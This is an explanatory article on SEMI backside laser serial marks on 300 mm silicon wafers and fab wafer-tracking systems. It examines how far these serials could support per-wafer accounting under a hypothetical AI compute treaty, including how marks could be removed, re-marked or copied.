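# Backside laser serial marks on silicon wafers and their use for per-wafer accounting under an AI compute treaty

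## Silicon wafers, wafer starts and what a treaty would need to count

Nearly every computer chip begins as part of a silicon wafer, a thin disc of very pure crystalline silicon. The largest wafers in common use are 300 mm across, and their makers laser a small machine-readable serial number on the back of each one. Chip factories (fabs) use these marks to tell wafers apart, mostly for commercial reasons such as tracing a defect to a particular wafer and its maker. The same numbers might also support wafer-by-wafer accounting under a treaty limiting AI computing power, but this use is hypothetical because no such treaty is in force as of early December 2026.

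### From supplier to packaged chip

A 300 mm wafer is about 775 micrometres thick and weighs about 128 grams. The maker polishes both faces and cuts a small notch into the edge, which lets machines find the orientation of the crystal. The circuits go on the front, and the mark goes on the back as a dot code that holds a short string identifying the maker and the individual wafer.

A wafer supplier grows a large single crystal from molten silicon, saws it into slices, then polishes, marks, cleans and inspects them. In its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the German supplier Siltronic lists polished wafers for memory chips. For highly integrated microprocessors, it lists epitaxial wafers, which have an extra layer of crystal grown on the surface. The supplier packs the wafers in sealed plastic boxes, typically 25 to a box, and ships them to the fab. Siltronic sells mainly to firms that make chips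 themselves, so there is often no dealer between the supplier and the fab.

At the fab, the boxes go into stock, where they may stay for weeks or months. When the fab needs the wafers, it moves them into its own carriers and groups them into lots, usually of 25 wafers, that go through the factory together. A wafer start is the moment a blank wafer enters production, when the fab releases its lot to the first production step. Managers use wafer starts per month to plan a fab's output, and analysts use them to compare fabs.

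The wafer then goes through hundreds of steps, or more than a thousand on the most advanced processes. Over about three months, machines repeatedly deposit thin films, print patterns with light, etch material away, implant atoms and polish the surface flat. The fab's manufacturing execution system (MES), the software that runs the production floor, records where each lot and wafer is and which steps it has been through. It usually identifies each wafer by a fab wafer ID, made up of a lot number and wafer number that the fab assigns, and the supplier's serial is at most a cross-reference in that record.

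Once the circuits are complete, testers probe the individual unpackaged chips, called dies. Backgrinding then thins the wafer from behind, which removes the supplier's mark. A saw or laser cuts the thinned wafer into dies, and a packaging plant, which may belong to another company in another country, mounts them on a base with electrical connections. For an AI accelerator, packaging also joins the processor die to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which come from different wafers made in different fabs. After the wafer is cut, tracing the product further requires a die ID, an identifier stored in the chip itself.

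### Who makes the wafers, and how many

Siltronic estimates that it and its four main competitors, Shin-Etsu and SUMCO of Japan, GlobalWafers of Taiwan and SK Siltron of South Korea, together meet roughly 75 percent of world demand for silicon wafers. Siltronic's three largest customers in 2025 were Intel, Samsung and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the contract manufacturer that makes most of the world's advanced AI processors. This concentration would make a treaty easier to administer, because the shipping departments of five companies could list most of the world's new wafers. Smaller makers supply the remaining quarter, and a state that wanted to hide some of its production would have good reason to buy from them.

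The industry reports wafer shipments by area. Evertiq's *Silicon wafer shipments increase 13.4% in Q3 as AI demand broadens* (2026) gives 3,756 million square inches for the third quarter of 2026, up from the 3,573 million that the industry association SEMI (2026) reported for the second. A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 109.6 square inches, so the third-quarter total would equal 34.3 million wafers, or 11.4 million a month, if all of them were 300 mm. The total includes other diameters, so 11.4 million a month is an upper limit on the number of 300 mm wafers shipped.

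A closer estimate of monthly 300 mm wafer shipments has to combine several sources. Semiconductor Engineering's *Wafer Shortage Improvement in Sight for 300mm but Not 200mm* cites an analyst's figure for 300 mm demand in 2022, printed as 7,200 wafers a month but evidently meant as 7.2 million. Mayuki Hashimoto, the outgoing chairman of SUMCO, said at a results briefing in early 2026, transcribed by Stock Alarm, that 300 mm volumes fell 11 percent in 2023, then rose 2 percent in 2024 and 9 percent in 2025. Those changes put 2025 at about 7.1 million a month. In SEMI's series, total silicon shipments in the third quarter of 2026 were about 16 percent above the quarterly average for 2025. If 300 mm shipments grew at the same rate, suppliers now ship a little over 8 million wafers a month. That assumption is probably cautious, because 300 mm volumes grew in 2025 while 200 mm volumes shrank. Still,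 the estimate could easily be off by a million in either direction.

Fab capacity is of the same order. SEMI (2023) forecast that it would reach 9.6 million 300 mm wafers a month in 2026. SEMI's *300mm Fab Outlook Report* (2026) tracks 424 fabs and production lines, including research and pilot lines, and projects that capacity will grow by 7 percent in 2026 and by about 8 percent a year from 2027 to 2029. At those rates, monthly capacity would grow by more than half a million wafers each year.

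Most of this silicon has little to do with AI. SEMI projects that memory alone will account for 4.1 million wafers a month of 300 mm capacity in 2026, according to EMSNow, and much of that memory goes into phones and ordinary computers. Hashimoto put the DRAM (working memory) made for AI at 500,000 to 600,000 wafers a month and expected 1.5 million within three to four years. The wafers relevant to a treaty on AI chips are therefore a minority of the total, and before production starts, a blank wafer bound for an AI processor can look exactly like one bound for a phone.

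### Why wafer starts matter to a limit on AI chips

If several states agree to cap the number of AI chips they make, each will want assurance that the others are not making more than they declare. Finished chips are small, numerous and easy to ship, whereas wafers are fewer and pass through very large plants that are hard to hide. According to the notes to a draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It, the AI chip supply chain as a whole is narrow enough to monitor, with perhaps two or three plants running the TSMC process family on which most AI chips depend.

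The number of wafers started also sets a limit on the number of chips that can come out. A common approximation for the number of whole dies on a round wafer is

N ≈ πd²/(4A) − πd/√(2A)

where d is the wafer's diameter and A the area of one die. The first term divides the area of the wafer by the area of a die, and the second subtracts the dies that the round edge cuts off. Take a die of 800 square millimetres, near the largest that a standard lithography machine can print in one exposure. The formula gives 88 minus 24, or about 65 dies per wafer before any losses to defects. Ten thousand undeclared wafer starts could then yield up to 650,000 large processor dies. The starts also come months before the chips do, so an inspector who learns of them early has time to ask questions while the wafers are still in the building.

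Counting wafer starts does not reveal what kind of chips a fab is making. The same production lines make processors for phones and for data centres, and a blank wafer has none of the features that distinguish an AI chip, such as its large memory and its circuits for multiplying matrices. The count therefore sets an upper limit on the fab's total output. To find out how much of that output was AI chips, inspectors would also need to know which design the fab printed on which wafers.

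They also can't infer wafer starts from suppliers' sales. SEMI's shipment totals include new wafers that fabs use only to test their equipment. Some 300 mm wafers go into bonding and advanced packaging, which Evertiq mentions as a source of demand. Fabs also stockpile wafers. Hashimoto told analysts that makers of logic chips, which include processors, kept buying more wafers than they put into production, and that a significant stock had built up, mainly for older processes. A state could cite any of these as an innocent explanation for a gap between wafers bought and wafers started, and the explanation would often be true.

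### Totals and individual items

An inspector who has only totals to work with can check a balance. For any period,

closing stock = opening stock + deliveries − wafer starts − other removals

where "other removals" covers test wafers, breakage, returns and resale. If the fab reports every term itself, it can make the equation balance however it likes. A fab that wants to hide 500 starts enters them as 500 test wafers. Even with honest deliveries from the supplier and an inspector counting the boxes in the stockroom, the split between starts and other removals rests on the fab's word.

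Item accounting means keeping track of separate, individually identified objects. Nuclear inspectors use it for items such as sealed fuel assemblies, which they can count and check against a list. For a bulk material such as uranium powder, they have to weigh and sample it and accept some measurement error. Wafers suit item accounting well because they are separate objects, fabs already handle them one by one, and each 300 mm wafer arrives with a serial number on it.

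With serial numbers, the fab has to account for each wafer on the supplier's delivery list individually, as in stock, in a particular production lot, broken, or made into chips on a certain date. An inspector can pick fifty serials at random from the list and ask to see each wafer or the record of what happened to it. The inspector can also take a wafer from a running lot, read the serial on its back and look it up. If the fab had recorded that wafer as scrapped six months earlier, something is wrong, even if the totals agree. Serials also expose a swap in which 500 declared wafers leave the building and 500 undeclared ones replace them. The total stays the same, but the fab can't produce the 500 listed wafers and has 500 others that aren't on the list.

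A serial number is useful because it links one wafer to one history. The total count of wafers can be correct even when the histories behind it are false. But the link holds only as long as the number on a wafer belongs to that wafer.

### Identification, authentication and four tests

Identifying an object means reading its label and finding the matching record, while authenticating it means establishing that the record was made for that particular object. A roadside camera, for example, identifies a car by its number plate. If a thief puts a copied plate on a car of the same model and colour, the camera reads the plate correctly but finds the record of another car.

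A supplier's mark identifies a wafer but does not authenticate it. The mark includes check characters that help a reader detect misreads, but they offer no protection against forgery because anyone can compute them from the rest of the string using a published rule. Authentication requires a secret that the forger lacks, a physical feature that nobody can reproduce at reasonable cost, or unbroken custody of the wafer since it was marked.

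Four questions decide how much weight an identifier can bear in a treaty:

- Is it unique, so that no two wafers anywhere legitimately carry the same string?
- Does it last as long as inspectors need it? For a check on deliveries it has to survive only until the wafer start. To connect a wafer to finished chips it would have to survive the whole of production, or hand over to another identifier before it disappears.
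- Is it hard to copy onto another object?
- Does someone other than the inspected party hold the record that goes with it?

In daily work, a fab mainly needs its wafer marks to be unique and durable, because it trusts its own database and has no reason to forge marks. Under a treaty, the fab or the government behind it might cheat, so it becomes just as important that the marks are hard to copy and that someone outside the fab keeps a record of them. Supplier serials look most promising for providing that outside record, because the wafer maker assigns them before the fab receives the wafer and is often a foreign company with its own shipping records. This advantage shrinks when the wafer maker and the fab answer to the same government, which could order both to keep matching false records.

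A mark on a wafer can fail in three ways. Removal by grinding, etching or polishing breaks the wafer's link to any record. Re-marking puts a new string on a wafer whose old mark is gone or unwanted, giving the wafer a false history. Copying puts a valid supplier serial on a second wafer, creating a cloned serial, and the two wafers share one history until someone reads both marks and compares them.

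## The mark a supplier puts on a 300 mm wafer

The mark on the back of a new 300 mm wafer is a rectangle of laser-made pits near the edge, smaller than a grain of rice. SEMI, the industry association that compiles the shipment figures, defines this symbol in its technical standard SEMI T7. SEMI based it on Data Matrix, a family of two-dimensional dot codes common on medicine packs and circuit boards. The symbol had to be machine-readable and take up very little of the fixed quality area, the part of the wafer that must meet the buyer's limits on flatness and defects.

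### A grid of 8 by 32 cells

Every T7 symbol has 8 rows and 32 columns and measures about 1 mm by 4 mm, according to *SEMI T7 Data Matrix Back Surface Marking*, a page by the marking-software vendor Barcodesoft. The cells are therefore about 125 micrometres apart. Each cell holds either a dot or smooth silicon. In T2, an older SEMI matrix code, a dot meant binary 1 and a smooth cell meant 0, according to the definition reproduced in Chemicool's *binary value*.

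Some of the 256 cells hold no data and only help the reader scan the symbol. GS1 (2018), the body behind the retail bar-code system, explains the layout in its guide to Data Matrix. A solid L along two sides lets the reader locate the symbol and determine its orientation. Alternating dots and gaps along the other two sides give the spacing of the rows and columns. The T7 symbol consists of two halves of 8 by 16 cells, each with its own border around 6 by 14 data cells. The symbol therefore has 168 data cells, enough for 21 groups of eight, called codewords.

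A wafer may also carry a string that people can read. M1.15, a SEMI standard from 2000 for 300 mm wafers, pairs the T7 symbol with an optional line of 12 characters on the same surface, according to *SEMI Wafer Marking Specifications*, an appendix to a Cognex wafer reader's manual. Barcodesoft's *Wafer Marking Studio* adds that M1.15 fixes the line's distance, position and angle relative to the symbol. At the character sizes given in Barcodesoft's *SEMI OCR Font & SEMI M12/M13 Standardization*, the line is 1.6 mm high and about 16 mm long, four times the length of the symbol.

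### Twelve characters

The symbol encodes 12 characters, which together form the supplier serial. The supplier chooses the first eight. A two-character supplier code and two check characters follow. An invented wafer from Siltronic's plant at Burghausen in Germany might carry the string K7Q20431WAB5:

| Part | Example | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Eight free characters | K7Q20431 | The supplier's own numbering |
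| Supplier code | WA | SEMI's list of codes |
| Check characters | B5 | Arithmetic on the first ten characters |

Eight characters allow 36⁸, or 2,821,109,907,456, combinations if the supplier may use any letter or digit in any position. At the current rate of a little over 8 million 300 mm wafers a month, the whole industry would need roughly 28,000 years to use them up under a single supplier code. SEMI's bar code for wafers leaves out the letter O, according to Barcodesoft's *Free BC-412 Barcode Generator*, and the same restriction here would still leave 2.25 trillion combinations. Using only digits would give 100 million numbers, and a supplier shipping 2 million wafers a month would use them up in about four years and then have to reuse old ones or change the format.

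The string only just fits into the symbol. Of the 21 codewords, 10 hold data and 11 hold error correction. In the simplest encoding mode, each letter takes up a whole codeword, so a string with many letters would not fit. A denser mode, C40, packs three capital letters or digits into two codewords. Twelve characters then need eight codewords, and the instructions to enter and leave the mode take the remaining two. The symbol has no room for a digital signature, which would let an inspector verify that the supplier issued the string, because a signature takes several hundred bits and the ten data codewords hold 80.

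To work out the check characters, marking and reading software commonly gives each character a value, from 16 to 25 for the digits and from 33 to 58 for the letters A to Z, and then chooses the last two characters so that

8¹¹v₁ + 8¹⁰v₂ + … + 8v₁₁ + v₁₂

is divisible by 59, where v₁ is the value of the first character and v₁₂ that of the last. For K7Q20431WA the rule produces B5. Because 59 is prime and larger than any difference between two character values, a single misread character always breaks the divisibility. So does swapping two different neighbours. A completely garbled string still passes about once in 59 times.

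The pair matters most for the readable line, which has no other protection against a camera or a person taking an 8 for a B. A forger need not even do the sum by hand, because Barcodesoft includes a small program in its font package that computes the characters for any string. (The company's newer page attributes the T7 check characters to the standard M13, while an older Barcodesoft page attributes them to M12.)

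### The list of supplier codes

The other fixed part of the string is a two-letter supplier code from a register that SEMI maintains. The June 2026 edition, *List of Wafer Supplier Identification Codes* (2026), contains about 240 of the 676 possible codes, and no code beginning with S is still free.

A supplier can have several codes, and one code can be listed under more than one company name. SUMCO appears under 14 codes, many of them left over from earlier company names. Shin-Etsu's wafer business, listed as SEH, has 11, several of which stand for single plants, while SK Siltron has one. GlobalWafers' Taisil branch has both GA and GT. The code TS appears twice, once for GlobalWafers in Taiwan and once for its former name, Sino-American Silicon Products. Chinese wafer makers such as Zing Semiconductor (ZS) and Xi'an ESWIN (EW) hold codes just as the five large suppliers do.

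Besides companies that make new silicon wafers, the list also includes glass and sapphire firms, businesses that recondition used wafers, and chipmakers such as Intel and Texas Instruments. SEMI warns that some of the listed companies no longer exist, and names such as RCA and Mullard still appear. Each company is responsible for reporting changes to its own entry.

A treaty body could use this list to identify the supplier named in a mark, and sometimes the plant. It would first have to establish which codes are in use and who controls each one. Because the list is public, a forger can copy a genuine code from it.

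### Error correction and forgery

Scratches, dirt and deposited films can hide dots or create false ones. Data Matrix therefore uses Reed–Solomon error correction, which can locate the wrong codewords and restore them, while check characters can only reveal that there is an error somewhere. ISO/IEC (2024), the current edition of the international standard for the code, sets out the correction method in detail.

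The encoder treats the ten data codewords as the coefficients of a polynomial m(x). It works in a finite arithmetic with exactly 256 values, one for each possible codeword, and computes the remainder

r(x) = x¹¹m(x) mod g(x)

where g(x) is a fixed polynomial of degree 11. The remainder has 11 coefficients, and these become the correction codewords. The full set of 21 codewords then corresponds to the polynomial

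c(x) = x¹¹m(x) + r(x)

In this arithmetic, addition and subtraction are the same operation, so c(x) is a multiple of g(x) and equals zero at all 11 points where g(x) does.

The reader decodes the dots into 21 codewords and evaluates their polynomial at those 11 points. If every result is zero, it accepts the symbol as read. Otherwise it uses the 11 results as equations to find and correct the errors. Each wrong codeword adds two unknowns, its position and its correct value, so 11 equations are enough to repair any five wrong codewords. Five codewords contain 40 cells, almost a quarter of the data area. The code can repair a blot that ruins all 40 of those cells, but it isn't guaranteed to repair six bad dots if each is in a different codeword.

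Computing the correction codewords requires no secret. In GS1's worked example, the string 123456 gives the data codewords 142, 164 and 186, and the correction codewords for the smallest square symbol are 114, 25, 5, 88 and 102. Anyone who encodes the same string in the same way gets the same numbers, so a forged T7 symbol has valid correction codewords. A reader may even find fewer errors in a fresh forgery than in a genuine mark that has been through a few hundred process steps.

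Error correction makes it difficult to alter one valid mark into another. Any two valid T7 symbols differ in at least 12 of their 21 codewords, and a laser can add dots but cannot remove them, so a forger has practically no chance of turning an existing mark into a particular other one. Writing a new mark on clean silicon is much easier, but the forger needs an unmarked surface or a way to remove the old mark.

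### Melting and vaporising silicon

SEMI assumes that a laser writes the dots in a T7 symbol one by one, but it does not prescribe how to make them. *A close look at laser marking of silicon wafers* (Scaroni and McKee, 1997) describes the process used at Lumonics, a maker of marking machines. The laser emitted infrared light with a wavelength of 1.064 micrometres, which penetrates about 250 micrometres into silicon at room temperature but only 36 micrometres at 300 °C, because hot silicon absorbs it much more strongly. As a short pulse heats the surface, the surface therefore absorbs more of the rest of the pulse. With the right pulse, melting stays within a layer about 2 micrometres thick. The molten silicon flows outwards into a low ring and solidifies before any of it can fly off.

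A stronger pulse also vaporises some of the silicon. The expanding vapour throws out droplets that may freeze onto the wafer, and it condenses into a powder with grains smaller than a micrometre. The droplets and powder can interfere with later polishing, and can damage circuits if they reach the patterned area.

The first commercial marks, from around 1979, were of this violent kind. Fabs accepted the spatter because they wanted lasting marks that people could read. Scaroni and McKee credit three researchers at the German wafer maker Wacker-Chemitronic, who obtained a patent in 1985, with working out how to tune the laser for gentler marking. By 1997 Lumonics was making clean dots 70 micrometres wide and 2.6 micrometres deep, each with a single pulse. Its machine fired 1,000 pulses a second and marked more than 250 wafers an hour, or one about every 14 seconds. At that pulse rate, a T7 symbol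 takes at most about a quarter of a second, so handling would take up nearly all of the time per wafer.

The trade calls the shallow, melted marks soft and the deeper ones hard or deep, but companies define the terms differently. In *Wafer marking*, an Infineon patent granted in 2001, Marx, Gerhard and Franke distinguished them by process, with soft marks melting the surface and hard marks vaporising it. SVM, a wafer distributor, uses the terms on its *Wafer Laser Marking Capabilities* page for two depths that a customer can order. Semiconductor Digest (2026) associates deep marks with unpolished wafers and soft marks with polished ones. Koo, Choi and colleagues (2015) proposed putting both kinds on the same wafer in *Semiconductor Wafers Including Indications of Crystal Orientation*, a patent application from South Korea.

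| Source | Soft mark | Hard or deep mark |
|---|---|---|
| Marx and colleagues | 0.5–1 µm | 5–100 µm |
| Scaroni and McKee | 2.6 µm | 5–20 µm |
| SVM | 1–5 µm | 5–100 µm |
| Koo and colleagues | 5 µm or less | above 5 µm, in some versions 45 µm or more |
| Semiconductor Digest | – | 50–150 µm |

The usual boundary is a depth of five micrometres. Depth is less closely tied to vaporisation than Marx and colleagues suggest, because a laser can also mark deeply with many small shots at the same spot.

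A camera can read very shallow marks. In *Laser marking micro ID for wafer identification* (2022), Zhang, Shu and colleagues made dots 15 to 70 micrometres wide and 0.3 to 3.8 micrometres deep on polished wafers, then tested the resulting codes with a commercial wafer reader. The smallest Data Matrix code it could decode measured 2.33 by 0.53 mm, and codes of 3.88 by 0.65 mm reached an average read rate of 100 percent. A standard T7 symbol is slightly longer than the latter and about one and a half times as wide, so it should be readable with some margin even when its dots are shallow, at least on clean polished silicon. An earlier paper by Zhang and colleagues, *Processing study of laser marking on Si wafer* (2021), reported dots less than 2 micrometres deep made without debris.

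### Marking before the polish

A few micrometres may be enough for reading, but suppliers cut deeper because the mark has to survive later processing. In a common sequence described in patents on laser-marked wafers, the supplier slices the crystal, rounds the edges of each slice and often laps or grinds it flat before marking it with a laser. The supplier then etches the wafer in a chemical bath and polishes both sides.

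Marking a wafer before it is etched and polished reduces the defects that the mark causes. In *Influence of Laser Marking on Silicon Wafer Properties*, Christ and Maurantonio (1983) compared wafers that were etched after marking with wafers that were not. When they heated the wafers in an oxidising atmosphere, crystal defects spread from the area around the mark on the unetched wafers, but wafers etched in acid or alkali developed none. They also found that an epitaxial layer grew more slowly on the raised slag around the dots than on the polished surface, but that marks engraved before polishing caused no spikes in the layer.

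Two more recent patent documents suggest what a supplier does. Patent Leaderboard's *Yoichiro Hirakawa*, a list of one inventor's patents, shows SUMCO as the owner of both inventions. In *Method of producing laser-marked silicon wafer and laser-marked silicon wafer* (2022), the inventor made dots 116 micrometres wide and 58 micrometres deep on the backs of 300 mm wafers. Each dot took 14 shots, seven with a wide beam and seven with a narrow one, and each shot went about 4 micrometres deeper. After a 15-micrometre etch and polishing that removed 5 micrometres from each side, a sloping part of the upper wall remained. With the conventional method, a rim more than 50 nanometres high, about a thousandth of the dot's depth, formed around each dot during polishing. The slope prevented this.

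The second document, *Method of Printing Laser Mark and Method of Producing Laser-Marked Silicon Wafer* (2022), is about strain in the crystal around the dots. The inventor again marked 300 mm wafers on the back, to a depth of 55 micrometres with 18 shots, and compared ultraviolet, green and infrared lasers. After an etch of 1.5 or 12.5 micrometres, strain remained around many of the dots made with green or infrared light but none of those made with ultraviolet. An etch of 50 micrometres removed the strain in every case but would cost too much, since suppliers usually etch away only several micrometres. Production marks may differ from the examples in a patent, but the two documents together suggest that the mark on a new 300 mm wafer may well be some 50 micrometres deep, ten or twenty times the depth of the soft marks in the readability tests.

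The patent application *Silicon Wafer with Laser Mark and Manufacturing Method of the Same* (March 2026) describes deeper dots, 80 to 110 micrometres deep, that should remain legible if a chipmaker grinds the marked surface during production. Heavy backgrinding would still remove them, because even a 110-micrometre dot reaches only about a seventh of the way through a 775-micrometre wafer.

Koo and colleagues note, however, that deep pits can cause a wafer to break under polishing pressure and that they collect particles and film residues during chip production. Their solution marks the crystal's direction with as few deep dots as possible and writes the identifying code in soft dots after polishing. A supplier using this method would ship wafers with serial numbers only a few micrometres deep. The depth of the mark could therefore differ between suppliers, and so could the amount of material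 someone would have to remove to erase it.

The depth of the mark might also help an inspector. A reader that decodes K7Q20431WAB5 returns the same string whether the dots are 3 or 55 micrometres deep, but under a microscope a freshly melted soft mark would look different from a deep one with etched and polished walls. That difference would be evidence only if the inspector knew what that supplier's marks looked like at the time, and somebody with a similar laser and etching bath could imitate those marks too.

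### The standards since 1988

The readable strings are older than the dot codes. SEMI M12 covers a 12-character serial number, and SEMI M13 covers an 18-character string. SEMI's revision histories give 1988 for the first editions of both. *Major Revision to Specification for Alphanumeric Marking of Silicon Wafers* (2020), by Nguyen, a SEMI staff member, gives 1989 for both. The revision histories are more precise, and they list a 1989 revision of M12 that may be the source of the later date.

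By 1993 SEMI had added two standards for codes that only machines read. T1 defines a bar code, 13 to 29 mm long, for the back of the wafer. T2 covered a two-dimensional dot matrix, and SEMI now lists it as superseded. T7 followed in September 1997, as suppliers were preparing for 300 mm production. SEMI later extended T7 to 450 mm wafers, and Solid State Technology's *Notchless wafer standard approved* reported the change just after the committee agreed to it. The current text of T7 dates from May 2016, and SEMI reapproved it in 2022.

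M12 and M13 overlap. Nguyen wrote that suppliers and users did not understand why there were two standards, and announced a plan to move all of M12 into M13 and then withdraw M12. That had not happened by May 2023, when SEMI issued technical revisions of both standards. The revised M12 leaves crystal properties to M13, so the committee may have settled for dividing the content more clearly between them.

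In SEMI's scheme, the M13 string directly states the wafer's dopant (the element added to make silicon conduct), approximate resistivity and crystal orientation. The M12 string is a key to a database record that stores the wafer's properties. A TSMC patent on tracking wafers through a fab, however, describes the T7 symbol as able to carry the dopant and resistivity, and Koo and colleagues list doping type, sheet resistance, production date and much else as things that a mark might indicate.

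T7 follows the M12 pattern of ten characters plus two check characters. An 18-character M13 string would not fit, because even in the dense C40 mode its characters alone need 12 codewords, and the symbol has 10 for data. T7 also has no separate field for dopant or resistivity. A supplier could reserve one or two of its eight free characters for such a code, but an outsider would need the supplier's key to interpret them. The TSMC description is right in that an inspector can use a T7 symbol to find the dopant and resistivity, usually through the supplier's records. An inspector without those records learns the wafer's supposed maker and its number.

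### What the standards leave to suppliers and buyers

SEMI standards are voluntary, so whether a given wafer has the symbol described in T7 depends on the purchase contract. Buyers have a strong practical reason to ask for it. Wafer World, a supplier that sells to smaller customers, warns that unmarked wafers do not work with the automated tracking in modern fabs. A seller of marked wafers has an interest in saying so, but a fab with thousands of lots on the floor probably could not manage without marks. The warning also implies that some people do buy unmarked wafers. A treaty that relied on supplier serials would therefore have to make the mark compulsory. It would also have to specify what the mark contains, because suppliers such as SVM let customers choose the character size and add a company logo.

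The supplier also assigns the numbers. SEMI's code distinguishes one company from another, but only the supplier ensures that no number appears twice under the same code. Old codes from mergers make this harder, since two plants that share a code have to coordinate their numbers. The supplier may count upwards, or build the number from the crystal, the position of the slice and the date. The choice matters for an accounting system because it affects how easily someone can guess valid serials. If a supplier counts upwards, anyone who has seen a few of its wafers can guess thousands of others. If it draws numbers at random from all 2.8 trillion and issues 240 million in ten years, a guess will match a real wafer about once in 12,000 attempts. Random numbers would not prevent anyone from copying a serial off a wafer they can see.

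Detecting a guessed serial requires comparing it with the list of serials issued. SEMI says the M12 string links a wafer to an "appropriate database system" but doesn't say who should run it. SEMI keeps the supplier codes but not the serials. The supplier has its production records, and the customer may receive the numbers for the wafers it has bought, but neither T7 nor M12 provides for an outside body to collect them. Without a list of issued serials, an inspector can check only that the supplier code exists and that the check characters are correct. The string K7Q20431WAB5 passes both tests, although its first eight characters are made up.

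## Tracking a wafer through a fab: the process in a TSMC patent

Once a wafer enters production, most of the information about it is in the fab's own records. *Methods for selectively forming identification mark on semiconductor wafer* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2021), TSMC's US patent 11,121,093, describes how those records might connect to the marks on the wafer. Its main subject is a smaller identification mark that leaves room for more chips, but it also describes sample production flows for 200 mm and 300 mm wafers. The inventors call these "merely examples", and a patent shows only what a company wanted to protect, so TSMC's production lines may work differently.

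### One wafer, two strings

The hypothetical wafer K7Q20431WAB5 would enter the 300 mm flow with a blank front and two marks on its back. One is the T7 symbol, and the other is a line of 12 characters, each drawn on a grid nine dots high and five wide. Both marks can hold the same string.

The fab then builds the transistors and the metal wiring above them. As it adds each layer, its processing tools read the 12-character line from the back, which the new layers don't cover. In the patent's 200 mm flow, which uses only front marks, the fab has to check after every layer whether the mark is still legible and, if it isn't, write another one higher up.

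When the wiring is complete, the fab adds a protective coating called the passivation layer and puts a new mark in its upper surface. In the patent's example, this mark has six characters, a dash and four more, such as P4M218-07C3. It is 3 to 5 mm wide and less than a millimetre high, so it fits in the narrow ring at the wafer's edge where there are no dies. The new mark typically differs from the one on the back, and the manufacturer keeps a database that links the two.

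The wafer then goes to a packaging and testing contractor, where backgrinding destroys both of the supplier's marks. After that, the contractor tracks the wafer by the front mark. The patent is inconsistent about who does the grinding, since in one of its claims the back is ground before the wafer leaves for the contractor. This matters to an inspector because, if the fab does the grinding, nobody outside the fab handles a finished wafer that still has its supplier serial.

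An older patent, *Semiconductor wafer edge marking*, listed backgrinding among the drawbacks of marks on the back and proposed a tiny dot code on the rim instead. A code on the upper bevel, the sloping part of the rim next to the front face, would survive grinding and last until the wafer is cut up, though deposited films might make it harder to read. If suppliers wrote their serials there, a finished wafer would still have its original number when it reached the packaging plant.

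### Boxes, slots and sorters

Wafers travel around a 300 mm fab in closed boxes with 25 slots. A full box weighs about 9.5 kg (Wang, Ho and colleagues, 2002, *Sorter Automatic Operations in A 300mm Fab*), which is one reason fabs want machines to move the boxes. While the wafers are in the box, nobody can see the marks on their faces. To read a mark, a machine has to pull the wafer at least partly out, which takes time and risks damage. For much of a wafer's journey, then, the fab identifies it by the box and slot recorded in the manufacturing execution system (MES), such as "box 3182, slot 7".

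A sorter connects this line to the actual wafer. It takes wafers out of a box, reads their marks and puts them back in whatever order the fab wants, in the same box or another one. Fortrend, which makes sorters, says their uses include checking suppliers' wafers on arrival and matching wafer IDs to the MES.

Reading every wafer once takes little machine time. Bailey and Clark (1999), who worked for a company selling wafer-tracking software, reported that their system could align, read and verify 25 wafers in under 90 seconds. At that speed, one sorter could read 100,000 wafers, a month's supply for a very large fab, in about 100 hours. If the fab sent the same wafers through a sorter at each of 1,000 process steps, it would need about 140 sorters running day and night.

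Fabs therefore use sorters at selected points. Wang and colleagues, then TSMC engineers, described a check that an operator or the tool-control software could start when needed. The sorter reads each wafer's T7 code and compares it with MES data. If a wafer doesn't match, the system highlights it on the operator's screen and holds the lot for investigation.

TSMC had good reason to want this. Wang and colleagues wrote that no matter how careful the operators were, the slot positions or the number of wafers kept disagreeing with the MES. Wafers had gone into the wrong tools with the wrong recipes, and such a mistake could corrode a tool and ruin thousands of wafers. The engineers were developing the automatic system for a fab already in mass production, so they probably saw these disagreements regularly.

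According to Semiconductor Digest, AMD's microprocessor fab in Germany installed more than 50 sorters and checked the ID of every wafer in a lot at every sort. A single mismatch with the production database put the whole lot on hold.

Some of the movement between slots is deliberate. Fabs systematically change wafers' positions at several points in the line and track the changes, as Akomer (2024) explains in *Fab benefits from an efficient operator interface combining frontside/backside macro inspection*. Suppose a tool sends wafers from odd-numbered slots to one chamber and wafers from even-numbered slots to another. If the defective wafers were all in odd slots at that step, engineers know which chamber to examine. If the wafers had stayed in the same slots throughout, engineers would have to consider every tool that treats odd and even slots differently.

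Lots also split and merge. Bailey and Clark mention 20 or more splits and merges in a thorough study of one process, and Wang and colleagues describe boxes that hold several lots at once. An inspector who wants to find K7Q20431WAB5 in the middle of production therefore needs its current box and slot, as the lot it started in may no longer exist.

### What a tool checks before it starts

Two SEMI standards govern the messages that a tool exchanges with the factory's host computer when a box of wafers arrives. E87 covers the box, and E90 covers the individual wafers. Almost all front-end fabs use this family of standards, according to 3D InCites' *GEM and GEM300 Adoption* (2020).

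Under E87, the tool first reads the box's ID. It then scans the slots to produce a slot map, which records the slots that contain a wafer and any wafer that is out of position. The tool or the host compares the ID and the slot map with the expected values. PDF Solutions' *Introduction to the SEMI E87 Standard* describes the purpose as ensuring that equipment processes the correct material.

E90 then follows each wafer as the tool's robot moves it. The tool's record of the wafer begins with an ID supplied in advance for that slot. In the state model reproduced in Critical Manufacturing's *Naming and Report Conventions*, a guide from a maker of MES software, the ID starts out as "not confirmed". Three things can then happen at a tool with a working reader:

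| Result of reading the wafer | Next state | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| The ID matches the expected one | Confirmed | Nothing further to resolve |
| The reader fails after several tries | Waiting for host | The host accepts or cancels the wafer |
| The reader finds a different ID | Waiting for host | The host accepts or cancels the wafer |

If the host accepts a wafer in either of the last two cases, the wafer's state also becomes "confirmed". An inspector who sees only the final state can't tell a successful reading from an override. If the fab has kept the event log and not edited it, the inspector can use it to tell them apart, because the standard treats the two as different transitions.

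A tool can also treat a box's identity as verified without reading it. A setting named BypassReadID allows this when the tool's box reader is missing or out of service. This is sensible in a fab that would otherwise have to stop the tool because of a broken reader.

Many tools may have no wafer reader. *Vision system tracks wafer processes* (Curran, 2003) describes a reader that Axcelis offered as an option on its ion implanters, machines that shoot atoms into the silicon. Most of the implanters Axcelis was then installing in 300 mm fabs had the reader, which read the mark before processing so that the implanter could apply the right recipe. E90 includes a setting for whether a reader is available, and it supported only one reader per tool until a proposed revision (SEMI, 2024). SEMI's E118 standard for wafer ID readers (SEMI, 2004) has been inactive since 2017.

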